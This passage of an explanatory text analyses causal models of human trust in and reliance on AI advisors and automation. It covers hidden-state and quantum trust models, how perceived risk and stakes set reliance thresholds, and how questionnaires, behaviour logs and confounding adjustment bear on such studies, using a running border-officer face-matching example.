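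### Trust as a hidden state

The second family of models does not require ratings. A modeller assumes that a person is always in one of a few unobserved states, such as low or high trust, and infers the state from the person's decisions. The model's initial probabilities give the chance of starting in each state, its transition probabilities give the chance of moving between states after each kind of event, and its observation probabilities give the chance of each decision in each state.

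If the advisor can choose some of its actions, and the modeller assigns a value to the results, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the latest event, not on anything earlier. The advisor keeps a running estimate of the person's state and picks the action with the highest expected value.

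*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) applied this to a simulated military search. Online participants searched 15 buildings per mission in either light armour, which took 3 seconds per building, or heavy armour, which took 7. Anyone wearing light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. A robot inspected each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and it was right 70% of the time. In one mission it gave only its finding and recommendation (low transparency), in another it added a bar showing its sensor reading (medium), and in a third it added both the bar and seven thermal images (high).

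In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) asked students to supervise a simulated robot that took objects off shelves. The robot either tried to do this alone or asked the student to steer its arm. During an attempt, the student could let the robot continue or interrupt it and collect the object herself. The robot's chance of success was 97% for easy objects and 75% for hard ones, where obstacles blocked the arm's direct path.

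| | Akash and colleagues | Mangalindan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Low or high trust, low or high workload | Low or high trust |
| What can change trust | Recommendation, whether the last one was right, transparency | Difficulty, outcome, whether the robot asked for help |
| Observations | Agreement with the robot, response time | Letting the robot continue or interrupting |
| What the robot chooses | Transparency | Whether to ask for help |
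| Data for fitting | 196 people, three missions each | 33 people, 71 trials each |
| Initial probability of high trust | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Probability of relying, high trust | 0.979 | 1.00 (easy), 0.94 (hard) |
| Probability of relying, low trust | 0.003 | 0.97 (easy), 0.43 (hard) |

Both teams estimated the trust probabilities with versions of the Baum–Welch algorithm, which adjusts them step by step to make the recorded decisions as likely as possible.

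In the model for the armour task, someone in the high-trust state agrees with the robot almost every time, and someone in the low-trust state almost never does. Suppose the robot initially estimates a probability of 0.87 that a participant has high trust. By Bayes' theorem, the estimate rises above 0.999 if she agrees with one recommendation and falls to 0.13 if she disagrees. "Trust" in this model therefore means little more than whether she agreed with the latest recommendation.

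The model's estimate of trust also reflects some of the participant's caution, which is distinct from trust. In the armour model, the chance of agreement depends only on trust, not on which armour the robot recommends. A participant who ignores the robot and always wears heavy armour would "agree" whenever it recommends heavy armour and "disagree" whenever it recommends light armour, so the model would infer that her trust rises and falls from building to building. The fitted probabilities show a similar pattern. After a recommendation of heavy armour, the probability of moving to high trust or staying there was always above 91%, and it was lower after a recommendation of light armour. Akash and colleagues attribute this difference to participants' caution, which seems right.

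The shelf model handles this better because the chance of reliance depends on task difficulty as well as trust. A student with low trust still lets the robot collect nearly all the easy objects. The fitted transitions are also plausible. Failure with an easy object turned high trust into low with probability 0.71, compared with 0.33 for a hard object. Success with a hard object restored trust with probability 0.64, but success with an easy object never did.

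Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help may increase trust. They estimate that a request for help with a hard object restored trust with probability 0.13, but the uncertainty of 0.17 is larger than the estimate, so the data are compatible with no effect.

Both teams then tested robots that used these estimates with new participants. In the armour task, always showing the thermal images led to the best decisions but slow responses. The adaptive robots' results fell between those for high and low transparency on both measures, and the designers could favour accuracy or speed by changing a weight in the model. In the shelf task, the adaptive robot asked for help with a hard object unless it estimated the probability of high trust to be above 0.73. Eighteen people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust, and their median scores were 84 and 69 respectively.

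We can't tell how much of the improvement in the second result came from tracking trust and how much came from asking for help, because the robot that ignored trust never asked for help. Mangalindan and colleagues calculated that, ignoring trust, attempting a hard object was worth 1.02 points on average and asking for help was worth 1 point. Since these values are nearly equal, a robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have been a natural third one to test, and would have helped separate the two effects.

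In both tests, the experimenters changed what the robot did, and the robot calculated its estimate of trust from past events and decisions. The tests therefore show that adapting to a person's past behaviour can help, but the same robots could have been programmed without the concept of trust.

This is a general problem with inferring a hidden state from reliance and then using it to explain reliance. Suppose a border post's log shows long runs in which an officer accepts nearly everything and long runs in which she checks nearly everything. A model with two hidden states would fit this log very well, and an analyst might call them "high trust" and "low trust". But perhaps the officer accepts nearly everything when an impatient supervisor is on duty and checks nearly everything when he is not. The model would fit equally well with the states named "supervisor present" and "supervisor absent",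 so the analyst cannot tell from the log which names are right.

Akash and colleagues explicitly assume that trust affects compliance, citing studies in which the two are correlated. Their estimates therefore describe how strong the effect would be if the assumption were true, but do not test the assumption.

An independent measure of trust can help show whether a model's hidden state should be called trust. Mangalindan and colleagues note that most work of this kind uses the name without directly justifying it. They asked students to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each shelf, and did not use these ratings to fit the model. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with the ratings, which is evidence that the hidden state is related to trust.

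They go further and call the state "isomorphic" to self-reported trust, but this seems too strong. On their fitted curve, the probability of high trust is 0.81 for a rating of 5 and 0.88 for a rating of 10, so the model barely distinguishes moderate from high reported trust. No student gave a rating below 3. Even a perfect match would not show that lower trust makes students interrupt more, because a recent failure might separately cause both the lower ratings and the interruptions.

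### When a question changes the decision

Hidden-state models assume that a person has some level of trust whether or not anyone asks about it, and that asking only reveals that level. Quantum models of trust do not assume this. They use the mathematics of quantum theory, in which a measurement can change the thing measured, but they do not imply that quantum physics explains how the brain works.

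One motivation for these models is that asking people for a judgment can change what they do next. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) showed 192 people, mostly online workers with some military graduate students, 21 pictures that an AI had supposedly annotated. They randomly assigned participants either to say whether they agreed with the AI or only to acknowledge its advice. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to delegate the decision to the AI in future. Those who had given a judgment were more willing to delegate. The simulated AI was right only 48% of the time, so their greater willingness was not an improvement.

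Humr and Canan use delegation as a proxy for trust. Delegation here is closer to an intention to rely on the AI, so the experiment does not show whether the question changed people's opinion of the AI or only their readiness to hand over the task. Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate, partly because earlier studies had found that people trust machines that are at least 70% to 80% reliable. This confuses a machine's reliability with a person's rating, but the cut-off probably did not create the result, since they report larger discrepancies with cut-offs of 50 and 60.

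The discrepancies concern the law of total probability. To see the problem, suppose a border service asks some officers whether they agree with the matcher before they decide what to do. Of these officers, 60% agree, and 90% of those go on to accept the result without checking. The other 40% disagree, but 30% of them accept it anyway (perhaps the queue is long). The share who accept is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

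Other officers decide without answering the question first, and 58% of them accept. If they silently form the same opinions as the officers who answered, and act on them in the same way, the law of total probability requires that 66% accept. Humr and Canan found such mismatches at most of the seven decision times they tested. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* (2025) also reports mismatches in earlier experiments, where participants chose how to act towards a face either directly or after labelling it good or bad.

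On the quantum reading, an officer whom nobody asks never settles on agreement or disagreement. Both possibilities remain open and have amplitudes, which are numbers whose squared size gives a probability. The model adds the amplitudes of the two routes to acceptance before squaring, and this produces an extra interference term:

P(accept) = 0.54 + 0.12 + 2 × √(0.54 × 0.12) × cos θ = 0.66 + 0.51 cos θ

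Here, θ is an angle that describes how the two routes combine. If cos θ = −0.16, the result is 0.58, as required. Asking the question makes the officer settle on an answer, which removes the interference and restores 0.66. (The smallest quantum model would also require the acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.3 to add up to 1, so Humr and Canan use a larger one.)

The classical reading is simpler. The question is a treatment, like a drug or a training course, and the two figures come from different conditions. If Q = 1 means that someone asks the question,

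P(accept | do(Q = 1)) = 0.66

P(accept | do(Q = 0)) = 0.58

The law of total probability applies within each condition but does not constrain the relation between them. Perhaps 60% of the unasked officers also agree with the matcher, but only 80% of these accept, along with 25% of those who disagree. Their total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58, which is consistent with the law. Such a difference between conditions could easily arise if saying "I agree" commits an officer to acting accordingly.

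Humr and Canan accept that a classical Markov model fits if its transition probabilities can differ between the conditions, but object that nobody could then test it empirically. This is true of the four numbers in the example. However, a quantum model with θ free can fit the same gap just as easily, and would also have fitted a figure of 0.45 or 0.75. A fair test would estimate θ in one situation and use it to predict the result in another. The classical account can also be tested with further experiments. For instance, if commitment is the reason for the effect, the effect should shrink when officers can change their answer before acting.

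Whichever reading is right, random assignment makes this good evidence that asking has an effect. Adding an "Agree or disagree?" button to a border officer's screen may change how often she follows the matcher, even if the matcher stays the same. Asking people directly about their trust might have a similar effect. Participants in the picture experiment rated their trust 40 times, but there was no comparison group that gave no ratings, so we don't know whether the ratings affected how their trust developed.

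### Trust as a wave

Other quantum models describe how trust changes between one rating and the next. Their classical competitor is the Markov walk, in which a person is at one definite level of trust at every moment and can move to a neighbouring level. The model predicts the probability that she will be at each level later on. In a quantum walk, she has amplitudes at many levels at once, which spread and interfere like waves, and giving a rating makes her settle on one level. Predicted trust drifts smoothly towards an equilibrium in a Markov walk with fixed rates, but can rise and fall repeatedly in a quantum walk.

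*A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* (Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. Seven participants judged whether each of 560 faces was real or AI-generated. After each judgment, they saw the verdict of a supposed AI, which was actually a program that agreed with them in 75% of trials. The participants rated the AI's reliability after every 28 trials.

The comparison uses only one participant's ratings, given on an 11-level scale, and Roeder and colleagues chose the parameters by exploration instead of formal fitting. For three versions of the model, they report the root mean square error, which measures the typical distance between prediction and rating.

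| Version | Markov error | Quantum error |
|---|---|---|
| All levels equally likely at the start | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Start centred on the participant's first rating | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The same start, with a link between the top and bottom levels in the quantum walk | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Roeder and colleagues conclude that the quantum model predicted the ratings better, but its error was smaller in only one of the three versions. They also say that the extra link improved its predictions, although that version has the largest error in the table. They argue that one overall error figure hides a change over time, since the ratings swung widely at first, which suits the quantum walk, and later settled, which suits the Markov walk. This may be right, but one participant is not enough to establish it. The Markov walk also had the same rates throughout, so it could not respond when the AI disagreed. A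 classical model whose transitions depend on events, like the two hidden-state models, can also produce ratings that rise and fall.

van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions*, extended the work to 34 participants and made the quantum walk depend on events. An agreement pushes the wave towards higher ratings, a disagreement pushes it towards lower ones, and a missed response lets it spread. They fitted four parameters to each participant's ratings, and the average error was between 3 and 6 points on the 100-point scale.

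These errors are small, but the model only has to predict one block ahead, because van der Meer and colleagues reset the wave after every block to centre on the participant's latest rating. They measured the error on the same ratings they had used for fitting, and did not compare the model with a Markov walk. For a participant whose ratings rarely move by more than 5 points, the simplest alternative, predicting that each rating equals the previous one, would do about as well.

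Neither quantum walk can show that trust affects reliance, because the participants gave their own answers before they saw the AI's verdict and so could not rely on it. The ratings are the outcome in the model, and the only possible causes are events such as agreement and disagreement.

van der Meer and colleagues also make a philosophical claim that matters for causal questions about trust. They write that causality relies on determinate states, whereas on their view trust has no definite value until someone asks about it. Suppose an officer waves an impostor through and nobody has asked about her trust. On this view she had no particular level of trust at that moment, so an inquiry could not ask what she would have done had it been lower. Even do(T = 1) would become ambiguous, since giving her a definite level of trust would already change her state, just as asking does.

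We could still ask about the effects of events, such as whether more disagreements would lower her next rating, and the quantum walk can answer that question. But giving up the other questions would be a large loss, and the quantum model has not yet clearly outperformed a classical one.

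## How risk enters between trust and reliance

The officer who asks a colleague to check a wanted man's passport trusts the matcher as much as before but has more to lose from a mistake. Researchers call this possible loss "risk", but they also use the word for other things, and they disagree about where risk belongs between trust and reliance.

### Actual and perceived risk

The actual risk of accepting a match depends on how often the matcher is wrong about such travellers and on what the border service loses from each error. Perceived risk is the officer's estimate of these two things, and she can be wrong about either. Better forgeries may raise the actual risk before any officer hears of them. Perceived risk may also rise when nothing at the border has changed, for example after a newspaper story about one impostor.

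If trust is a probability, perceived risk already contains it. Let p be the probability the officer gives to the advice being right, and Ca what she thinks accepting bad advice would cost. Her perceived risk, as an expected loss, is

(1 − p) × Ca

A negative correlation between ratings of trust and of perceived risk may therefore arise only because perceived risk is defined partly in terms of trust. To find out how risk affects reliance, we need the perceived stakes, Ca, which are the part of perceived risk that does not include trust.

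The formula also shows that risk can be high even when trust is high. With p = 0.8 and Ca = 2, the expected loss is 0.4. With p = 0.95 and Ca = 100, it is 5, so the officer trusts the advice more but faces over twelve times the risk. Even with fixed stakes, trust and risk are not proportional, since raising trust from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the risk. Solhaug, Elgesem and Stølen (2007) state this conclusion in the title of *Why Trust Is Not Proportional to Risk*, and *Risk, Trust, and Bias* also notes that risk can exist where trust is high.

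### Where risk belongs in the graph

Risk can be a condition that decides how much trust is enough. Mayer and colleagues give it this role when they propose that a person takes a risk once her trust exceeds a threshold set by perceived risk. Chancey and colleagues (2017) examined it as a condition for trust to carry the effect of reliability to reliance. With S for the perceived stakes, the graph is

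```
T --> R <-- S
```

Psychologists often draw an arrow from risk to the arrow between trust and reliance. In a causal graph, arrows point only to variables, so trust and risk both point to reliance (R), and the function f_R determines how they combine.

Risk can also be a cause of trust:

```
S --> T --> R
```

The stakes can affect an officer's opinion of the matcher, even though the software works the same way whoever stands in front of the camera. She might reasonably expect a wanted man to choose the passport of someone who looks like him, and so expect more errors when the stakes are high. She may also feel less comfortable leaving an important decision to a machine. If the stakes also affect R directly, they confound trust and reliance, as experience does in the officer graph.

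Some evidence supports this arrow. Pearson (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human gave conflicting information. Trust in the human increased with perceived risk, while trust in the automation was lower when workload was higher. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, including an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024) that varied risk. In that experiment, trust in AI fell relative to trust in humans when risk was high, and Fike and colleagues report that risk influenced stated trust more than actual reliance. This favours an arrow from S to T, although a change in ratings is hard to compare with a change in choices. Researchers also need to specify which aspect of risk they mean. *The importance of incorporating risk into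 human-automation trust* (Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, 2022) separates perceived risk from a person's propensity to take risks.

Finally, a loss can be the result of misplaced reliance. This is the chain from trust through acceptance to the loss L, with E added for whether the advice is wrong:

```
T --> R --> L <-- E
```

The risk in this graph is actual risk, so the officer's opinion of the stakes does not appear.

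A loss can in turn change both trust and the perceived stakes. To join the graphs without a loop, we can give each traveller separate variables, just as we can for separate days:

```
traveller 1:   S1 --> T1 --> R1 --> L1
               S1 --> R1

afterwards:    L1 --> S2
               L1 --> T2

traveller 2:   S2 --> T2 --> R2 --> L2
               S2 --> R2
```

The graph leaves out E and the arrow from T1 to T2 to save space. The arrows from L1 apply only if the officer learns of the loss.

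### How much trust is enough

*Risk, Trust, and Bias* includes a rule from Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998) for calculating the threshold. The officer should accept advice without checking it if her trust exceeds 1 − Cv/Ca, where Cv is the cost of checking and Ca is again the cost of accepting bad advice.

The rule follows from comparing two average costs. If she accepts, she loses Ca whenever the advice is wrong, which she expects with probability 1 − p. If she checks, she pays Cv every time but catches every error. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

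(1 − p) × Ca < Cv

Dividing by Ca and rearranging gives

p > 1 − Cv/Ca

Suppose the officer's trust is 0.8 and a check adds 1 unit of loss, mostly by delaying the queue. The values in the last column below are calculated without assuming that checking catches every error.

| | Ca = 10 | Ca = 2 | Ca = 10, checking misses half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of accepting | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
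| Expected cost of checking | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 |
| Threshold for accepting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Better choice | Check | Accept | No difference |

The same trust produces different reliance in the first two columns because the stakes differ. In the last column, checking is less useful, so accepting requires less trust. If checking misses a share m of the errors, the general threshold is 1 − Cv/((1 − m) × Ca).

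The rule assumes that the officer can only accept the match or check it. An officer who thinks a match has only a 0.2 probability of being right might do better to reject it without checking. If turning away a genuine traveller costs 4, rejecting the match has an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the cost of a check.

It also assumes that she cares only about the average loss. A cautious officer may prefer a certain loss of 1 unit to a small chance of a disaster, even when accepting has the lower average loss. All the losses have to be in the same units, which means deciding how many minutes of queueing are as bad as one admitted impostor. The probability p must be the one for *this* traveller, so it must reflect any reason to think the matcher does worse on people like him.

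Ca also depends on the advice. Accepting a wrong match admits an impostor, while accepting a wrong mismatch stops a genuine traveller. If these errors carry losses of 10 and 1, as the Calgary researchers assumed in their face experiment, and a check carries a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.9 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The officer should then accept every mismatch unchecked. This strange policy follows from assuming that stopping a genuine traveller is no worse than making a check.

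The formula must use the actual costs to prescribe what the officer should do, but the costs as she sees them to predict what she will do. Suppose her trust of 0.8 is calibrated, but she thinks accepting an impostor costs 2 when it really costs 10. She accepts, and the average loss is 2 units per traveller instead of 1. Teaching her more about the matcher's accuracy would not help, because she already judges it correctly.

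The rule also implies that trust has no single effect on reliance. Suppose high trust in the officer table means p = 0.95, low trust means p = 0.8, and checking costs 1. An officer with high trust accepts whenever Ca is below 1/0.05 = 20, and one with low trust accepts whenever it is below 1/0.2 = 5. The table's acceptance rates would then follow if officers saw the stakes like this:

| Perceived cost of accepting bad advice | Novices: share of travellers | Experts: share of travellers | Who accepts |
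|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 70% | 30% | Officers with high or low trust |
| Between 5 and 20 | 20% | 20% | Only officers with high trust |
| Above 20 | 10% | 50% | Nobody |

Trust makes a difference only for the middle 20% of travellers. An experiment that raised trust from 0.8 to 0.95 would find no effect if the travellers were all harmless tourists or all suspected murderers. A researcher who used only one of these groups might wrongly conclude that trust never affects reliance.

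### Models that weigh trust against risk

Wisniewski and colleagues compare whole distributions of outcomes instead of two average costs. Their example is a driver on her usual motorway route to work. In one situation, she has plenty of time, and an outdated navigation system suggests local roads that may be congested when she gets there. In another, an accident has blocked every lane, and a modern system that forecasts traffic tells her to take the next exit. Each situation has one distribution of arrival times if she follows the system and another if she does not. The actual distributions determine whether she ought to follow it, but she forms her intention from how she perceives them.

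They call the prospects with the system its trustworthiness and the prospects without it the risk. This reverses the usual effect of risk on reliance. A driver who hears that the motorway is terrible today perceives more risk in their sense, which is a reason to follow the navigation system. An officer who thinks a false match would be a disaster perceives more risk in the ordinary sense, which is a reason to check the match. Two surveys could therefore find opposite relations between "perceived risk" and reliance even if people in both made decisions in the same way.

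The cost rule can represent both meanings. Ca is what the officer could lose by following bad advice, while her prospects without the matcher depend on the cost and quality of her own check. If she expects to miss half the errors, those prospects are poor, so her threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

Comparing distributions is more general than the rule, but it predicts less. When following the navigation system makes the driver more likely to arrive early but also more likely to arrive late, her choice depends on which she cares about more. Wisniewski and colleagues leave how she weighs the two to the wider literature on decision making. They use the model to make a good point about calibration: a driver can judge the navigation system accurately and still follow it when she shouldn't, because she underrates her own ability to find the way or is especially averse to some outcomes.

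*A Conceptual Model of Trust, Perceived Risk, and Reliance on AI* (Solberg, Kaarstad and colleagues, 2022) also connects these variables in one framework, for AI decision aids in organisations. Their institute in Norway, IFE, offers the framework in *Trust in AI* for research and for projects that help organisations introduce such systems. Organisations can use a conceptual model to decide to measure perceived risk alongside trust, so that they do not mistake worry about the stakes for a low opinion of the software, but they need data to estimate how much either one changes reliance.

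### Risk perception in three experiments

Three experiments are relevant to these arrows. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had people ask a chatbot for investment advice. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about using chatbots for health information. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked people to judge written advice on financial decisions.

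| | Reani and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Kapadia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,256 | 500 | 285, with four ratings each |
| What the researchers randomised | The chatbot's picture, name and manner of communicating | A standard disclaimer or one of four sets of warnings | Style of advice, source label, group of scenarios |
| Main measures | Human-likeness, trust, perceived risk | Trust, confidence in deciding when to rely on AI | Safety concern, trust, intended reliance |

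All three randomised something, but none could set trust or perceived risk directly, and none recorded whether people acted on advice.

Reani and colleagues expected a human-like chatbot to gain more trust, and trust to reduce perceived risk. They compared eight chatbot designs, covering every combination of image (computer or human photograph), name (a code or David) and communication style (machine-like or human-like). The designs changed how human-like the chatbot seemed, but explained only 1.6% of the variation. The designs had no detectable effect on cognitive trust, which concerns competence (p = 0.604), or affective trust, which concerns warmth and goodwill (p = 0.275).

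The link between trust and perceived risk is therefore only an association. With both kinds of trust in the regression, each extra point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.36 points less perceived risk on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of affective trust was associated with about 0.1 points more perceived risk, although the abstract reports that human-likeness reduces perceived risk through both kinds of trust. The affective result was no longer significant once the regression included financial knowledge.

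Reani and colleagues draw the arrow from trust to perceived risk, which reverses the graph in which risk causes trust. Their data fit either direction. Someone who thinks the advisor is competent may see less danger in its recommendation, but someone who already thinks shares are dangerous may conclude that an advisor that recommends them is incompetent. Participants were also rating the risk of following an investment recommendation, and even an excellent advisor can recommend an investment that might lose money.

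The health experiment gives much better evidence that information about risk can change trust. Participants in the four warning groups read cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a chatbot's bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how chatbots make such errors. The comparison group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes". Everyone looked at the same five scripted health conversations before rating their trust.

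Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 with the warnings and 3.13 without them, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific warnings lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. The effect of explaining how the errors arise was smaller and uncertain (p = 0.071).

The difference between the general and health-specific warnings is easier to interpret than the difference between the warnings and the disclaimer. People in the warning groups also rated the importance of each card and wrote down their thoughts, which may have made them more critical whatever the cards contained. Both warning groups did this, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them.

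Zhou and colleagues randomised the warnings but did not measure perceived risk separately, so we don't know how the warnings worked. A card about false medical advice could make people think errors are more frequent, which lowers p, or more harmful, which raises Ca. Their trust scale would not separate these two effects well, because it includes both willingness to follow the chatbot's advice and beliefs about its competence. A person could score lower because she now has more to lose, even if her opinion of the chatbot's accuracy has not changed.

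Lower trust did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with warnings and 3.97 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.227). The warnings shifted people's preferences from chatbots towards ordinary web search by about 0.3 standard deviations for both medical questions and help with impairments, but had no clear effect for emotional companionship. Different thresholds for different tasks would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because lonely people who want someone to talk to may not care much about factual errors.

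The financial study comes closest to testing whether the stakes change the relation between trust and reliance. Kapadia and colleagues wrote eight scenarios, four with high stakes, such as whether to go to graduate school, and four with low stakes, such as whether to buy travel insurance. High stakes raised safety concern by 0.44 standard deviations and were associated with slightly lower trust and intended reliance, by 0.11 and 0.16 standard deviations. But the stakes varied only between scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios might explain these results.

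Perceived risk also varied with the style of the advice. Advice in the style of a financial planner raised 0.25 standard deviations less safety concern than advice in the style of an AI, although the facts and the recommendation were the same. Because Kapadia and colleagues randomised the style, this is evidence that style has a causal effect on how safe advice seems.

They then tested whether the stakes changed the links between people's appraisals of the advice and their trust, and between both of these and intended reliance. Neither result was significant after correction for testing several features of the scenarios (p = 0.104 and p = 0.737). Without the correction, the first p-value would have been just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

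This is only weak evidence against the threshold rule. Suppose people's comfort with following advice equals their trust when the stakes are low, and their trust minus one point when the stakes are high. Everyone then needs one more point of trust to be equally comfortable at high stakes, but each additional point of trust still adds one point of comfort. A test for whether the stakes change the strength of the link between trust and comfort would find no change, even though the threshold had moved.

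A better measure of such a shift is the difference in intended reliance between high and low stakes among people with equal trust. In the full model this was only about 0.05 standard deviations, but that model also controls for safety concern, which removes part of the effect of the stakes. The wording of the questions is also a problem, because participants rated whether they *would trust* the advice in the character's situation and whether they would feel comfortable following it. Both answers already take the stakes into account, and the questions are so similar that a strong association between the answers was almost certain. A more direct test would keep one story and one recommendation, change only the sum of money at stake, ask how likely the advice is to be right, and record who checks it.

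## What observing trust and reliance can show

Researchers can measure trust and reliance without changing either. A border service, for example, could give its officers a questionnaire about the matcher and compare their answers with the log of their decisions to estimate the association between trust and acceptance. How much the service can learn from this about the effect of trust depends on what the questionnaire and the log record, and on what else it knows about its officers.

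### What questionnaires measure

The questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12.

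Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this is justified. They showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked in one video and failed in the other. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave wrong answers, for example that the sky is brown. Viewers rated the AI after each video.

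If the 12 ratings all reflect one attitude, a statistical model with a single hidden quantity should fit them well, but it fitted badly. A model with separate quantities for trust and distrust did better, with a comparative fit index of 0.952 instead of 0.887 (Scharowski and colleagues wanted at least 0.95). On another measure, they wanted an error below 0.06. Neither model met that threshold, with errors of 0.103 for the model with separate quantities and 0.157 for the model with one.

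The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70 in a group that combined people who had just seen a video of an AI succeeding with people who had just seen one of an AI failing. Each video pushes the two scores in opposite directions, so the correlation may well be weaker among people who saw the same video.

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are distinct, citing their correlations with emotions. Trust correlated more strongly with positive emotions (0.41) than with negative ones (−0.32), while distrust correlated more strongly with negative emotions (0.46) than with positive ones (−0.17). But some people give high ratings to whatever they are asked, and this habit would raise all four correlations and produce the same pattern. It would also make the seven positive statements cluster apart from the five negative ones.

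Whichever explanation is right, a single average can hide the difference between low trust and active distrust, which matters for reliance. An officer on her first day may have little trust in the matcher without distrusting it, while a colleague who has seen it pass three impostors actively distrusts it. If officers with low average scores check more, we can't tell from the average whether low trust is enough to make them check or whether it takes distrust.

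The viewers only watched other people interact with an AI, so the experiment did not measure reliance. A questionnaire can measure an attitude very well even if that attitude has no effect on what people do.

### What records of behaviour measure

A log of decisions avoids the problems of self-report but has problems of its own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. In 20 of them, at least some participants answered before they saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The main measures of appropriate reliance differ in what they leave out.

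| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | How often the final decision matches the advice | Whether the person would have decided the same way alone |
| Switch fraction | How often the person changes her first answer after seeing the advice | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Over-reliance | How often she ends up agreeing with wrong advice | Whether she had already made the same mistake |
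| Under-reliance | How often she rejects correct advice | Whether her own first answer was correct |
| Relative AI reliance | How often she switches when her first answer was wrong and the advice is right | Cases where her first answer matched the advice |
| Relative self-reliance | How often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong | Cases where her first answer matched the advice |

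Suppose two officers each judge 100 travellers alone and then see the matcher's result. The first officer's judgment already matches the result for 85 travellers, and she switches for 3 of the other 15. The second officer's judgment matches it for 60, and she switches for 28 of the other 40. Both have an agreement fraction of 88%, but the matcher changed 3 of the first officer's decisions and 28 of the second's. (Asking for a first answer may itself affect the final one, as asking people whether they agree with an AI did in Humr and Canan's experiment.)

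Trust ratings cannot replace these measures. Two officers might have the same high trust in the matcher, even though one follows all its recommendations and the other catches most of its errors. Raees and Papangelis warn that a high trust rating does not indicate appropriate reliance, since people may trust a system because it tends to agree with them.

Some researchers treat reliance as a form of trust, called "demonstrated trust". The label is harmless, but inferring trust from people's acceptance of the AI's advice makes "trust causes reliance" true by definition.

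Measuring trust and reliance from different decisions only partly helps. An analyst could classify officers as trusting if they often accepted the AI's advice in January, then find that these officers also accept it more often in February. This would be a real finding, because it could have turned out differently, but it shows only that officers' habits last. The same pattern could appear even if all officers trusted the AI equally, for example if some had an impatient supervisor in both months.

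### Adjusting for experience

Now suppose the border service has a good questionnaire, and that the officer table from the start describes its staff. Novices make up 80% of the officers with high trust and 20% of those with low trust. The acceptance rates in the two groups are

P(R = 1 | T = 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P(R = 1 | T = 0) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

The gap of 0.44 is between a group of mostly novices and a group of mostly experts, and novices accept more at every level of trust.

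To estimate the effect of trust, we compare officers of equal experience and then average over the whole force. In symbols, this is the adjustment formula:

P(R = 1 | do(T = t)) = Σₖ P(R = 1 | T = t, K = k) × P(K = k)

The sum runs over the two levels of experience. The formula uses the share of novices among *all* officers, 50%, in place of their share among officers who happen to have trust t. It gives

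P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(R = 1 | do(T = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

The effect of trust is therefore 0.20, less than half of the observed gap. A course that gave every officer low trust would reduce unchecked acceptance to 50%, but a manager who read the survey as a forecast would expect 38%.

The formula gives the right answer only if trust and acceptance have no common cause besides experience. The survey must also include officers with high and low trust at each level of experience. If every novice trusted the matcher, the survey would have no data on novices who didn't, and the service would have to guess the 0.7.

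The service also has to record experience accurately. Suppose the personnel file puts 20% of officers in the wrong group, at random. Each recorded group then still mixes novices and experts, so comparing officers with the same *recorded* experience gives an effect of 0.38 and removes only about a quarter of the confounding.

If the service did not record experience at all, it has only the 0.82 and the 0.38, and trust might have no effect whatsoever. For example, suppose that officers accept 90% of results under an impatient supervisor and 10% otherwise, regardless of their trust. If 90% of trusting officers and 35% of the others have such a supervisor, the acceptance rates are

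0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.38

These are exactly the rates in the survey.

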